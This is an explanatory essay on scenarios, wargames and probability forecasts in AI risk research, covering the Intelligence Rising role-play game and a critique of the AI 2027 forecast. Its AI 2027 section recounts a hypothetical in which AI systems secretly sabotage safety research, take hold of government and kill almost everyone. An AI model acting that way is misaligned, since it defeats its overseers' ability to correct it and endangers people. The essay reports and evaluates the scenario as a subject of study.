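# Scenarios, Role-Play and Probability Forecasts in AI Risk Research

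## What scenarios, role-play and probability forecasts produce

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, through accidents, misuse or conflict between the states and companies that build it, and how people could prevent that harm. Much of the field concerns systems that nobody has built yet and events with no close precedent, so researchers have borrowed methods from military planning, business strategy and the psychology of judgment. They write scenarios, run role-play exercises and state forecasts as probabilities.

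A scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without a probability attached. A narrative scenario presents them as a dated story with actors, decisions and causes. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In a role-play exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or wargame, people act as decision-makers and their interacting choices produce the course of events. A probability forecast assigns a numerical chance to a precisely defined event happening by a stated date, such as a 20% chance that a particular treaty enters into force before 2030.

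A scenario is a story in which one author or team decides what every actor does. In role-play, no single person has that control. Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that participants in scenario planning explore possible futures as a team, while role-play places them in opposing roles to see what strategies emerge. Role-play produces a record of what each player did and how the others responded. For example, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists recurring storylines from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. Such a record is evidence of how those players behaved under those rules, and separate experiments are needed to show whether role-play also predicts what real decision-makers will do. A forecaster, by contrast, produces a number that anyone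 can score once the forecast's date has passed.

### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario planning means writing a small set of contrasting scenarios and testing plans against them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, began using it. The strategist Herman Kahn pioneered the method at RAND. Nuclear war was an obvious use for it, because no general had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Kahn said scenarios could supply "ersatz experience" in such a situation, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020).

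The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business when it took it up in the late 1960s. When oil prices jumped in 1973, Shell coped much better than its competitors, and other firms noticed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that by 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. Shell's success is weak evidence that the method works, since it is one case, famous because it went well, and many things besides planning affect how a company fares in a crisis. Even Paul Schoemaker, an advocate of scenario planning and one of the most cited writers on it, has called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal".

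Picking the likeliest future was never the aim. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe the standard procedure, which practitioners call "intuitive logics":

- The team lists what it regards as fixed about the future and what it regards as uncertain.
- It groups these elements into clusters, drawing arrows wherever one element affects another.
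- It picks the two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty, and settles on two contrasting outcomes for each.
- Crossing the outcomes gives four combinations, and the team writes a story leading from the present to each.
- It then checks the organisation's existing strategies against all four.

A strategy that works in every scenario is robust, and one that fails badly in some of them needs to be changed or given a fallback. Nobody has to state a probability, which Wright and Goodwin present as the method's attraction when events are rare or unprecedented and any probability would be hard to defend.

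### How to score a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, a convenient benchmark.

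Squaring the error rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, the same as stating 50%.

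A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's "70%" events fail to happen about three times in ten. Ten outcomes are also too few to show much. A forecaster whose "70%" events really happen only half the time still has about a 17% chance of seeing seven or more out of ten come true. With a hundred such forecasts, it is fairly easy to tell this forecaster from a well-calibrated one.

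Forecasting tournaments produce large numbers of forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 geopolitical events over two years. It found that individual differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time, which luck alone would not produce.

It is less clear what a good record on such questions implies about an event that can happen at most once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that sceptics as far back as John Stuart Mill have doubted that unique events can have probabilities at all, while others answer that every event is unique in some respect and that its probability depends on the reference class, the set of similar cases chosen for comparison. Wright and Goodwin point out that weather forecasters are very well calibrated, perhaps because they get quick,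 unambiguous feedback on each prediction. Forecasters of rare catastrophes get no such feedback, so nobody can measure their calibration on those events and any bias goes unnoticed. Adding forecasters does not necessarily help. Avin warns that expert estimates about AI could all be flawed in the same way, and prefers to treat expert surveys as data about what experts currently believe.

### The case against detailed stories

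The main objection to narrative scenarios starts from the conjunction rule, under which two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. A story comes true only if every step in it happens. If it has ten steps, each 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%. Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged, yet readers tend to find more detailed stories more believable.

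The classic evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and the other judged the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The combination must be less probable, because relations could also be suspended for other reasons, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. A second question to the forecasters, about oil, and a question to 245 Canadian undergraduates produced the same error.

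| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US-Soviet relations suspended: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and relations suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000: 2.2% | California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

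*Average (geometric mean) probability judgments for 1983.*

Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People also read scenarios this way outside the laboratory, where a reader of the invasion story rarely sees the outcome on its own for comparison.

A causal link between two details seems to be a large part of why people judge the pair more likely than one alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the combination. When they moved the age to an unrelated second man, the error rate fell to 29%. To test whether people were simply taking "probable" to mean "plausible", they dropped the word and offered a bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Players chose a sequence of colours from a list and could win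 $25 if it came up. Among those playing for real money, 65% chose a sequence that was another option with one extra roll added at the front, which made it less likely. The longer sequence had a higher share of green and looked more like the die.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, and they say their results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary life. The errors also become much less common when the wording leads people to count cases. When the heart attack question asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. When it instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

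Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining its cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. This shifted their predictions about whether the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but not their predictions of its win-loss record.

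These were mostly students answering questions outside their expertise. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions, ran scenario exercises with specialists, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had them work through different ways in which Canada might break up or hold together, and ran a similar exercise on the future of Japan's economy. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes summed to more than one, which is incoherent whichever outcome occurs. Someone who puts 50% on break-up and 70% on survival should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if Canada splits and 70 cents for one that returns a dollar if it does not. Buying both guarantees a loss of 20 cents.

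The open-minded "foxes", who draw on many ideas, fared worst, although Tetlock had otherwise found them to be better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. Foxes could find something convincing in every story, and they raised their probabilities accordingly. This result is awkward for scenario consultants, because they sell the service of stretching a client's sense of what is possible. In Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the chapter a fascinating exception to the book's main finding.

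### Why an improbable story can still be useful

Defenders of scenarios can accept the arithmetic. Every exact history is improbable, including the one that will actually happen. Wright and Goodwin say that each detailed scenario produced by their own preferred method has an "infinitesimal likelihood" of coming true. A planner needs the probability of the class of futures that the story represents. Suppose that a thousand different sequences of events all end with a government seizing an AI company, and that each has a 0.02% chance. Together they make the seizure 20% likely, and a plan prompted by one of the stories may work for most of the others.

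This is a good reply, but it requires the author to say which features define the class and which are only there for colour. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a missed date or a wrong company name counts against the scenario. The reply also doesn't justify using the story to estimate how likely the class is. Tversky and Kahneman take a similar view. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help to set bounds on a probability, but they object to using them as the main way to judge one. They add that stories make outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

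Planners also usually write several conflicting scenarios, hoping to loosen people's attachment to the future they already expect. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, offers some support for this. He had MBA students choose a strategic question and forecast quantities that mattered to it, such as market share, with a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. Schoemaker argues that two biases offset each other, because people are usually overconfident and make their ranges too narrow, while a vivid story makes an outcome they had ignored feel likelier than it should. The stories have to be believable for this to work. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports that when Schoemaker asked people to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges could shrink because they did not believe the reasons.

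Schoemaker's study of his students had no control group, and a study with one suggests the opposite. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two or none before asking for forecasts over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised people's confidence, and two conflicting scenarios did not bring it back down. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured how sure people said they felt, and a person can give a wider range while feeling surer of it. Still, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one and were more confident in them.

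The evidence closest to real planning comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who ran day-long workshops for US transport agencies. Executives and public planners judged whether to make particular investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, both before and after working with scenarios. At one agency 55% of the individual judgments changed, and at a seaport almost 70% did. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, but experts became more favourable to an investment that had proved useful in the scenario they worked with and less favourable to one that had not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making the investments, which is close to what the method's founders intended. These workshops had no control group either, and less than half of the 30-year period needed to judge the flexible plans has passed.

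## Intelligence Rising: role-playing a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge started it in 2017 as free-form role-play, and in 2019 they began turning it into a game with written rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described the project after more than 30 events, which had between 3 and 70 players each.

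"Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play" argues that role-play suits AI because the outcome depends on how several powerful actors respond to one another, nobody has a good list of what those actors could do, and many large organisations may have to work together. These conditions come from earlier work on policy games. The paper adds two more from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. The situation should involve large changes, so that past cases are a poor guide, and the decision-makers should be in conflict.

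Someone writing a scenario alone has to guess how the Chinese government would react to a secret project at an American company, then how the company would react to that, and each guess depends on the one before. In a role-play, the players respond to one another, often without knowing what the others are planning. Avin and colleagues also want players to surprise one another, and suggest as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

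All of this supports role-play as a way of exploring possibilities. Avin and colleagues also say that role-play predicts better than unaided judgment in certain situations, relying on experiments by Armstrong and his collaborator Kesten Green.

### Experiments on role-play and prediction

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reported sessions based on real disputes. In a typical session, two pairs of people prepared for 20 minutes as opposing sides, then negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Other people read about the same dispute and predicted the outcome without acting it out. Both groups chose from the same short list of outcomes. One dispute, between American football players and club owners in 1982, was still unresolved at the time. The role-plays ended in a strike 60% of the time, while only 27% of the people giving opinions expected one. The players later went on strike.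 Across five disputes, role-play matched the real decision 56% of the time, compared with 16% for opinions and an expected 25% for random guessing.

Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs, who discussed the dispute from the decision-makers' point of view but did not face an opponent. Their predictions were almost the same as those of people who had not seen the descriptions.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) extended the comparison to eight conflicts and added experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The new cases included a corporate takeover and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq and Syria massed troops in a dispute over water from the Euphrates.

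| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |
| Students using unaided judgment | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Picking at random | – | 28% |

*Average accuracy across Green's eight conflicts.*

Few people expected role-play to predict decisions better than game theorists. When Green asked 77 people who had come to hear talks on the subject, their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-play 40%. Pooling the sessions made role-play more accurate still. Its most common result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. Green and Armstrong later tested the advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. In *Role Thinking*, students who did so were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 60%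 for groups that acted out the same nine conflicts.

These results are impressive, but they come from little research. Green could find no comparable studies besides his own and Armstrong's, and the two sets of figures overlap because three of his eight conflicts appear in Armstrong's chapter with the same role-play results. There was no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so Green tested their judgment rather than the theory itself. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible outcomes after the dispute had ended, so they could make sure the list included the real one, which nobody can do for the future of AI.

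Most of the experiments also involved two sides and one decision with three to six possible outcomes, whereas an AI race involves more parties and a long chain of decisions. Nobody can give the players an accurate description of technology that does not exist yet. Armstrong himself found no advantage for role-play when many parties interact. His example is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where participants represent states and interest groups choosing a presidential candidate. On the 12 occasions when an opinion poll was also available, the convention and the polls each picked eight of the eventual nominees.

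A long game, like any detailed story, also becomes less likely to be accurate with each event it adds. If role-players get each decision right 62% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get five in a row right only 9% of the time. A full game of Intelligence Rising contains at least 32 policy actions, so its storyline is very unlikely to forecast events accurately. The experiments give more support for using the game to study single decisions, such as whether a company that is ahead will stop to check its system.

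### How a turn works

The usual teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent, most often with two or three players each. Microsoft or the Chinese search company Baidu sometimes replaces one of the companies. According to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a game lasts four to six rounds of about 30 minutes. Each round represents two years.

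1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public. Players invent these themselves. They might pass a law, bribe a rival's researchers or blockade Taiwan. To carry them out they draw on four scores: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget.
3. Each team assigns its AI researchers to projects, again in public or in secret. A technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which, sets the options. For example, a general language model earns a team an extra point of research talent. Related projects include a text-completion product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds soft power.
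4. The facilitator resolves every team's choices at once, rolling several six-sided dice for each. A five or a six is a success.
5. The facilitator describes what happened and updates a score for global stability. New AI products also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

The tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Radically transformative AI, which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. It can be a single agent pursuing goals or a broad collection of AI services. A team wins by developing radically transformative AI safely, or by holding a three-point lead in one of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or a team develops radically transformative AI without enough safety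 measures.

### What players did in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their 2025 study in *Futures* on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Much of the evidence comes from facilitators' memories, and facilitators had completed a record form for only 17 of the games. Three facilitators (Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher) each listed what they had learned, then grouped their answers into themes in a session led by a fourth author, Alexander Saeri.

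As a result, the study mostly gives frequencies in words, such as "most games" or "quite a few games". Armstrong recommends using the proportions as forecasts, so if four role-plays out of five ended in a strike, he would forecast an 80% chance of one. Forty-three games would be plenty for this kind of count, but only if the facilitators had tracked the same outcomes in every game.

Espionage was among the most common events. Teams stole secret algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. This often happened late in the game, when one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber power. A team that had neglected security could lose its whole advantage in the final turn.

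Rival states often began negotiating only near the end of a game, and under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacks were often cyberattacks, though some games involved military conflict and a few involved the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators think that players on the losing side felt justified because they saw a rival's success as a threat to their state's survival. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, set back safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

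No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games and many of the players already knew about the risks. Some games included a pause earlier in development, and those games often ended better.

Some of these patterns come partly from the game's rules, so it helps to separate what the designers and facilitators supplied from what the players added.

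| Pattern | Supplied by the rules or the facilitator | Added by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Governments mostly reacted to the latest problem |
| Espionage | Teams have cyber scores and can act in secret | Most teams used underhand methods while condemning them in public |
| Broken agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | Usually at least one party defected |
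| Swings in US policy | Dice help decide an election every two turns | New presidents often abandoned earlier commitments |
| National blocs | Each state and each company is a separate team | China and its company planned together without instructions to do so |

The first row is the weakest evidence about the real world, because the designers built the game so that governments would have to catch up. Similarly, the study reports that governments find it harder to nationalise AI companies in the West than in China, but facilitators made American teams pass extra dice checks to do it.

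The rules left players freer to decide whether to attack a leader or delay a dangerous system, so those choices are more informative. But the game still pushed players towards risk, partly because nobody is hurt if a pretend system goes wrong. Play also stops after the last turn, so a team that waits never benefits from its caution, whereas a real company still exists after a six-month delay.

One of Armstrong's cases suggests that the finding should still be taken seriously. He asked groups to play the board of Upjohn, a drug company, and decide how to respond to medical scientists' unanimous recommendation to take its drug Panalba off the market. None of the 83 groups withdrew it, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the regulators by legal and political means, as the real company did. Of 71 people who answered as themselves, only 2% chose that option. People playing a company's leaders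 may therefore take risks that they would reject in their own name, and real leaders may do the same.

### The final safety roll

In many games, more than one team developed radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each of those teams then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly.

Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an 80% chance of being safe. Under this rule, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) with two, and about 51% (0.8³) with three. For three systems to give an 80% chance of a good ending, each would need about a 93% chance of being safe. Theft lowers the chance of a good ending whenever it allows another team to deploy.

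The designers set the rule for how the number of systems, which the players decide, affects the outcome. Rolling a separate die for each system makes the failures independent. Real developers might use the same safety methods and share the same flaws, in which case their systems would tend to succeed or fail together. If the three systems always did so, the chance of a good ending would stay at 80%. The rule also excludes the possibility that people could use a safe system to contain an unsafe one. The roll is a clear way to teach why several developers could be more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough for disaster, but playing the game cannot show whether one failure would be enough.

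### How reliable the findings are

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their study. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the article. They also compared notes regularly over the years, so their recollections are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The players came from similar circles. The team found groups largely by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK and 7 in the US. Five were at conferences for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made the moves more realistic, but many of them probably already shared the facilitators' worries.

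Who the players were matters most for the findings about China. The study describes China as typically more responsible and predictable than the United States, but the players were mostly Americans and Europeans, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The finding is better evidence of how these players imagine China than of how its government would behave. Armstrong found that the choice of players seems to make little difference in role-play, but he had little evidence, and he still recommended casting people who resemble those they represent.

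The game also missed some important companies. The designers concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a much smaller company. Start-ups went on to lead much of the progress, but they appeared in the game only as occasional shocks. The facilitators also say they found it hard to represent companies that released their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta.

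The designers did better on the speed of progress. They made the technology tree advance faster than their median forecasts, partly to unsettle players' expectations and partly to keep the politics familiar throughout the game. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed this pace as a limitation. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported "to our chagrin" that the sped-up version had proved surprisingly accurate.

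The designers deserve some credit for the tree's accuracy, since they designed it more than two years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. But they did not compare dated predictions with events, so they have no score to compare with those of other forecasters. Because the designers created the tree and the players only moved through it, its accuracy is some evidence of the designers' technical judgment but very little evidence about whether role-play can predict what governments and companies will decide.

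The facilitators describe the game as primarily educational rather than predictive. Their impression is that it can greatly change what players believe about AI, making them more aware of cybersecurity and humbler about their own plans. Testing this requires evidence from the players, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in their 2025 article that a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way and would appear "in due course".

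In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" of ways to govern advanced AI. The study leaves out games that used it, so its findings describe an older design. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, lists five versions of the game, including a board game and a free-form exercise for training senior decision-makers. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs the project and has begun to work on other games. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a June session in which the charity, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency would present Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science. Because it covers only five years, researchers could compare what players decide with what real institutions do, if the organisers keep full records from the start.

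## AI 2027: a dated story offered as a forecast

Five authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the race to advanced AI unfolds, and they offer it as a forecast, whereas in Intelligence Rising the players decide how the race goes. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

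The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Through 2026, its AI systems get better at programming and begin to speed up AI research. By early 2027, they can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the rest of the year, each generation of AI helps build a better one, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. The loop ends in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

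Meanwhile the systems become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain carries on. The AIs build successors that share their goals, spread through the government and direct a rapid build-up of robots. The United States and China agree to run new AIs that serve both sides, but the systems on both sides are misaligned, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the new systems, but they turn out to be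 aligned.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

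AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy," though it also calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. As evidence that the attempt is worthwhile, it cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. That scenario got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips.

Every added detail makes a story less probable, so the AI 2027 team had to decide what accuracy could mean for such a detailed one. In *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland says they chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and accepted that many smaller details were unlikely. For example, he recalls giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop.

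Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have worked either, because the story would have contained too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few surprises.

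The team also published numerical forecasts with the story. The forecast of computing power fed directly into the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, when the draft was already set in 2027. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so, Lifland says, these forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. They show why the team found 2027 plausible.

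### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title was the authors' modal year for superhuman AI, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, were later than the title suggests. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

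The two measures differ because AGI might arrive soon but could also take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, and the forecaster sees a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

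Newspapers later compared the old modal year with new medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their forecasts. The authors concede they had not reported their medians very prominently. They added an explanation to the scenario's website in November 2025.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most disputed part of the project is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on when AI will automate coding. It estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

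METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The length of tasks that AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

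4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months, ten times the first doubling period, and never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how capable a superhuman coder has to be. Jurkovic's central estimate of the required time horizon was 1.5 months, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval that extended to 1,200 years.

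| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | If doubling time stays constant | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

*Time to get there from a 15-minute horizon, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. The full model also adds time to make the AI cheaper and faster, and speeds up progress as AI helps with research.*

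In mid-2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. It pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, not on how capable AI is today. When another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved out to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs but used a fixed value for the 10%.

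The physicist then fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. The choice between them therefore could not be settled by the data alone and had to rest on argument. Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument was that people need few extra skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. The physicist doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

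The critique also found that even the model's "exponential" version speeds up, because it separately assumes that AI accelerates AI research. A graph that the authors had shared to illustrate their forecast did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty, withdrew one of their arguments for the curve and agreed that the graph misrepresented the model. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland replied that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He added that even without superexponential growth, the rest of the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He also said that nobody can forecast AGI from data alone.

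The physicist has the stronger case about the model. Its output depends heavily on a number the forecasters chose by intuition, and the simulation makes that number look more like a measurement than it is. But the critique does not show that 2027 was implausible, and a simpler curve would also have required a judgment about how long the trend would last.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, moving the median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 under the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 under the other method. That December, the team replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in the years leading up to it. The same month, the team added a disclaimer to its *Timelines Forecast*, saying that the forecast "relies substantially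 on intuitive judgment".

Some later evidence supports the disputed claim that time horizons grow superexponentially. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that they already do on large software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working indefinitely. AI still has trouble recognising its mistakes on many other kinds of task.

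### Whether the storytelling carries the argument

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the story uses narrative technique where it should use forecasting. The story introduces five AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last, and Marcus says it never explains how anyone could build them. When the technical account is thin, the text switches to politics, and the reader learns about Agent-3 from a presidential briefing. He adds that the scenario's own supplement shows only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, a much weaker claim than the one most readers take away.

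Marcus also multiplies probabilities. If the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. This figure depends almost entirely on assuming that the developments are independent. If the first has a 5% chance, but each success makes the next one 80% likely, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.8^7, or about 1%, which is more than 250 million times higher. Advances in AI probably depend on one another in this way, since the story's central claim is that each system helps to build the next.

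One of Marcus's own predictions now looks wrong. He expected agents like Agent-1 to remain at the stage of demonstrations and debugging "for years". By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.
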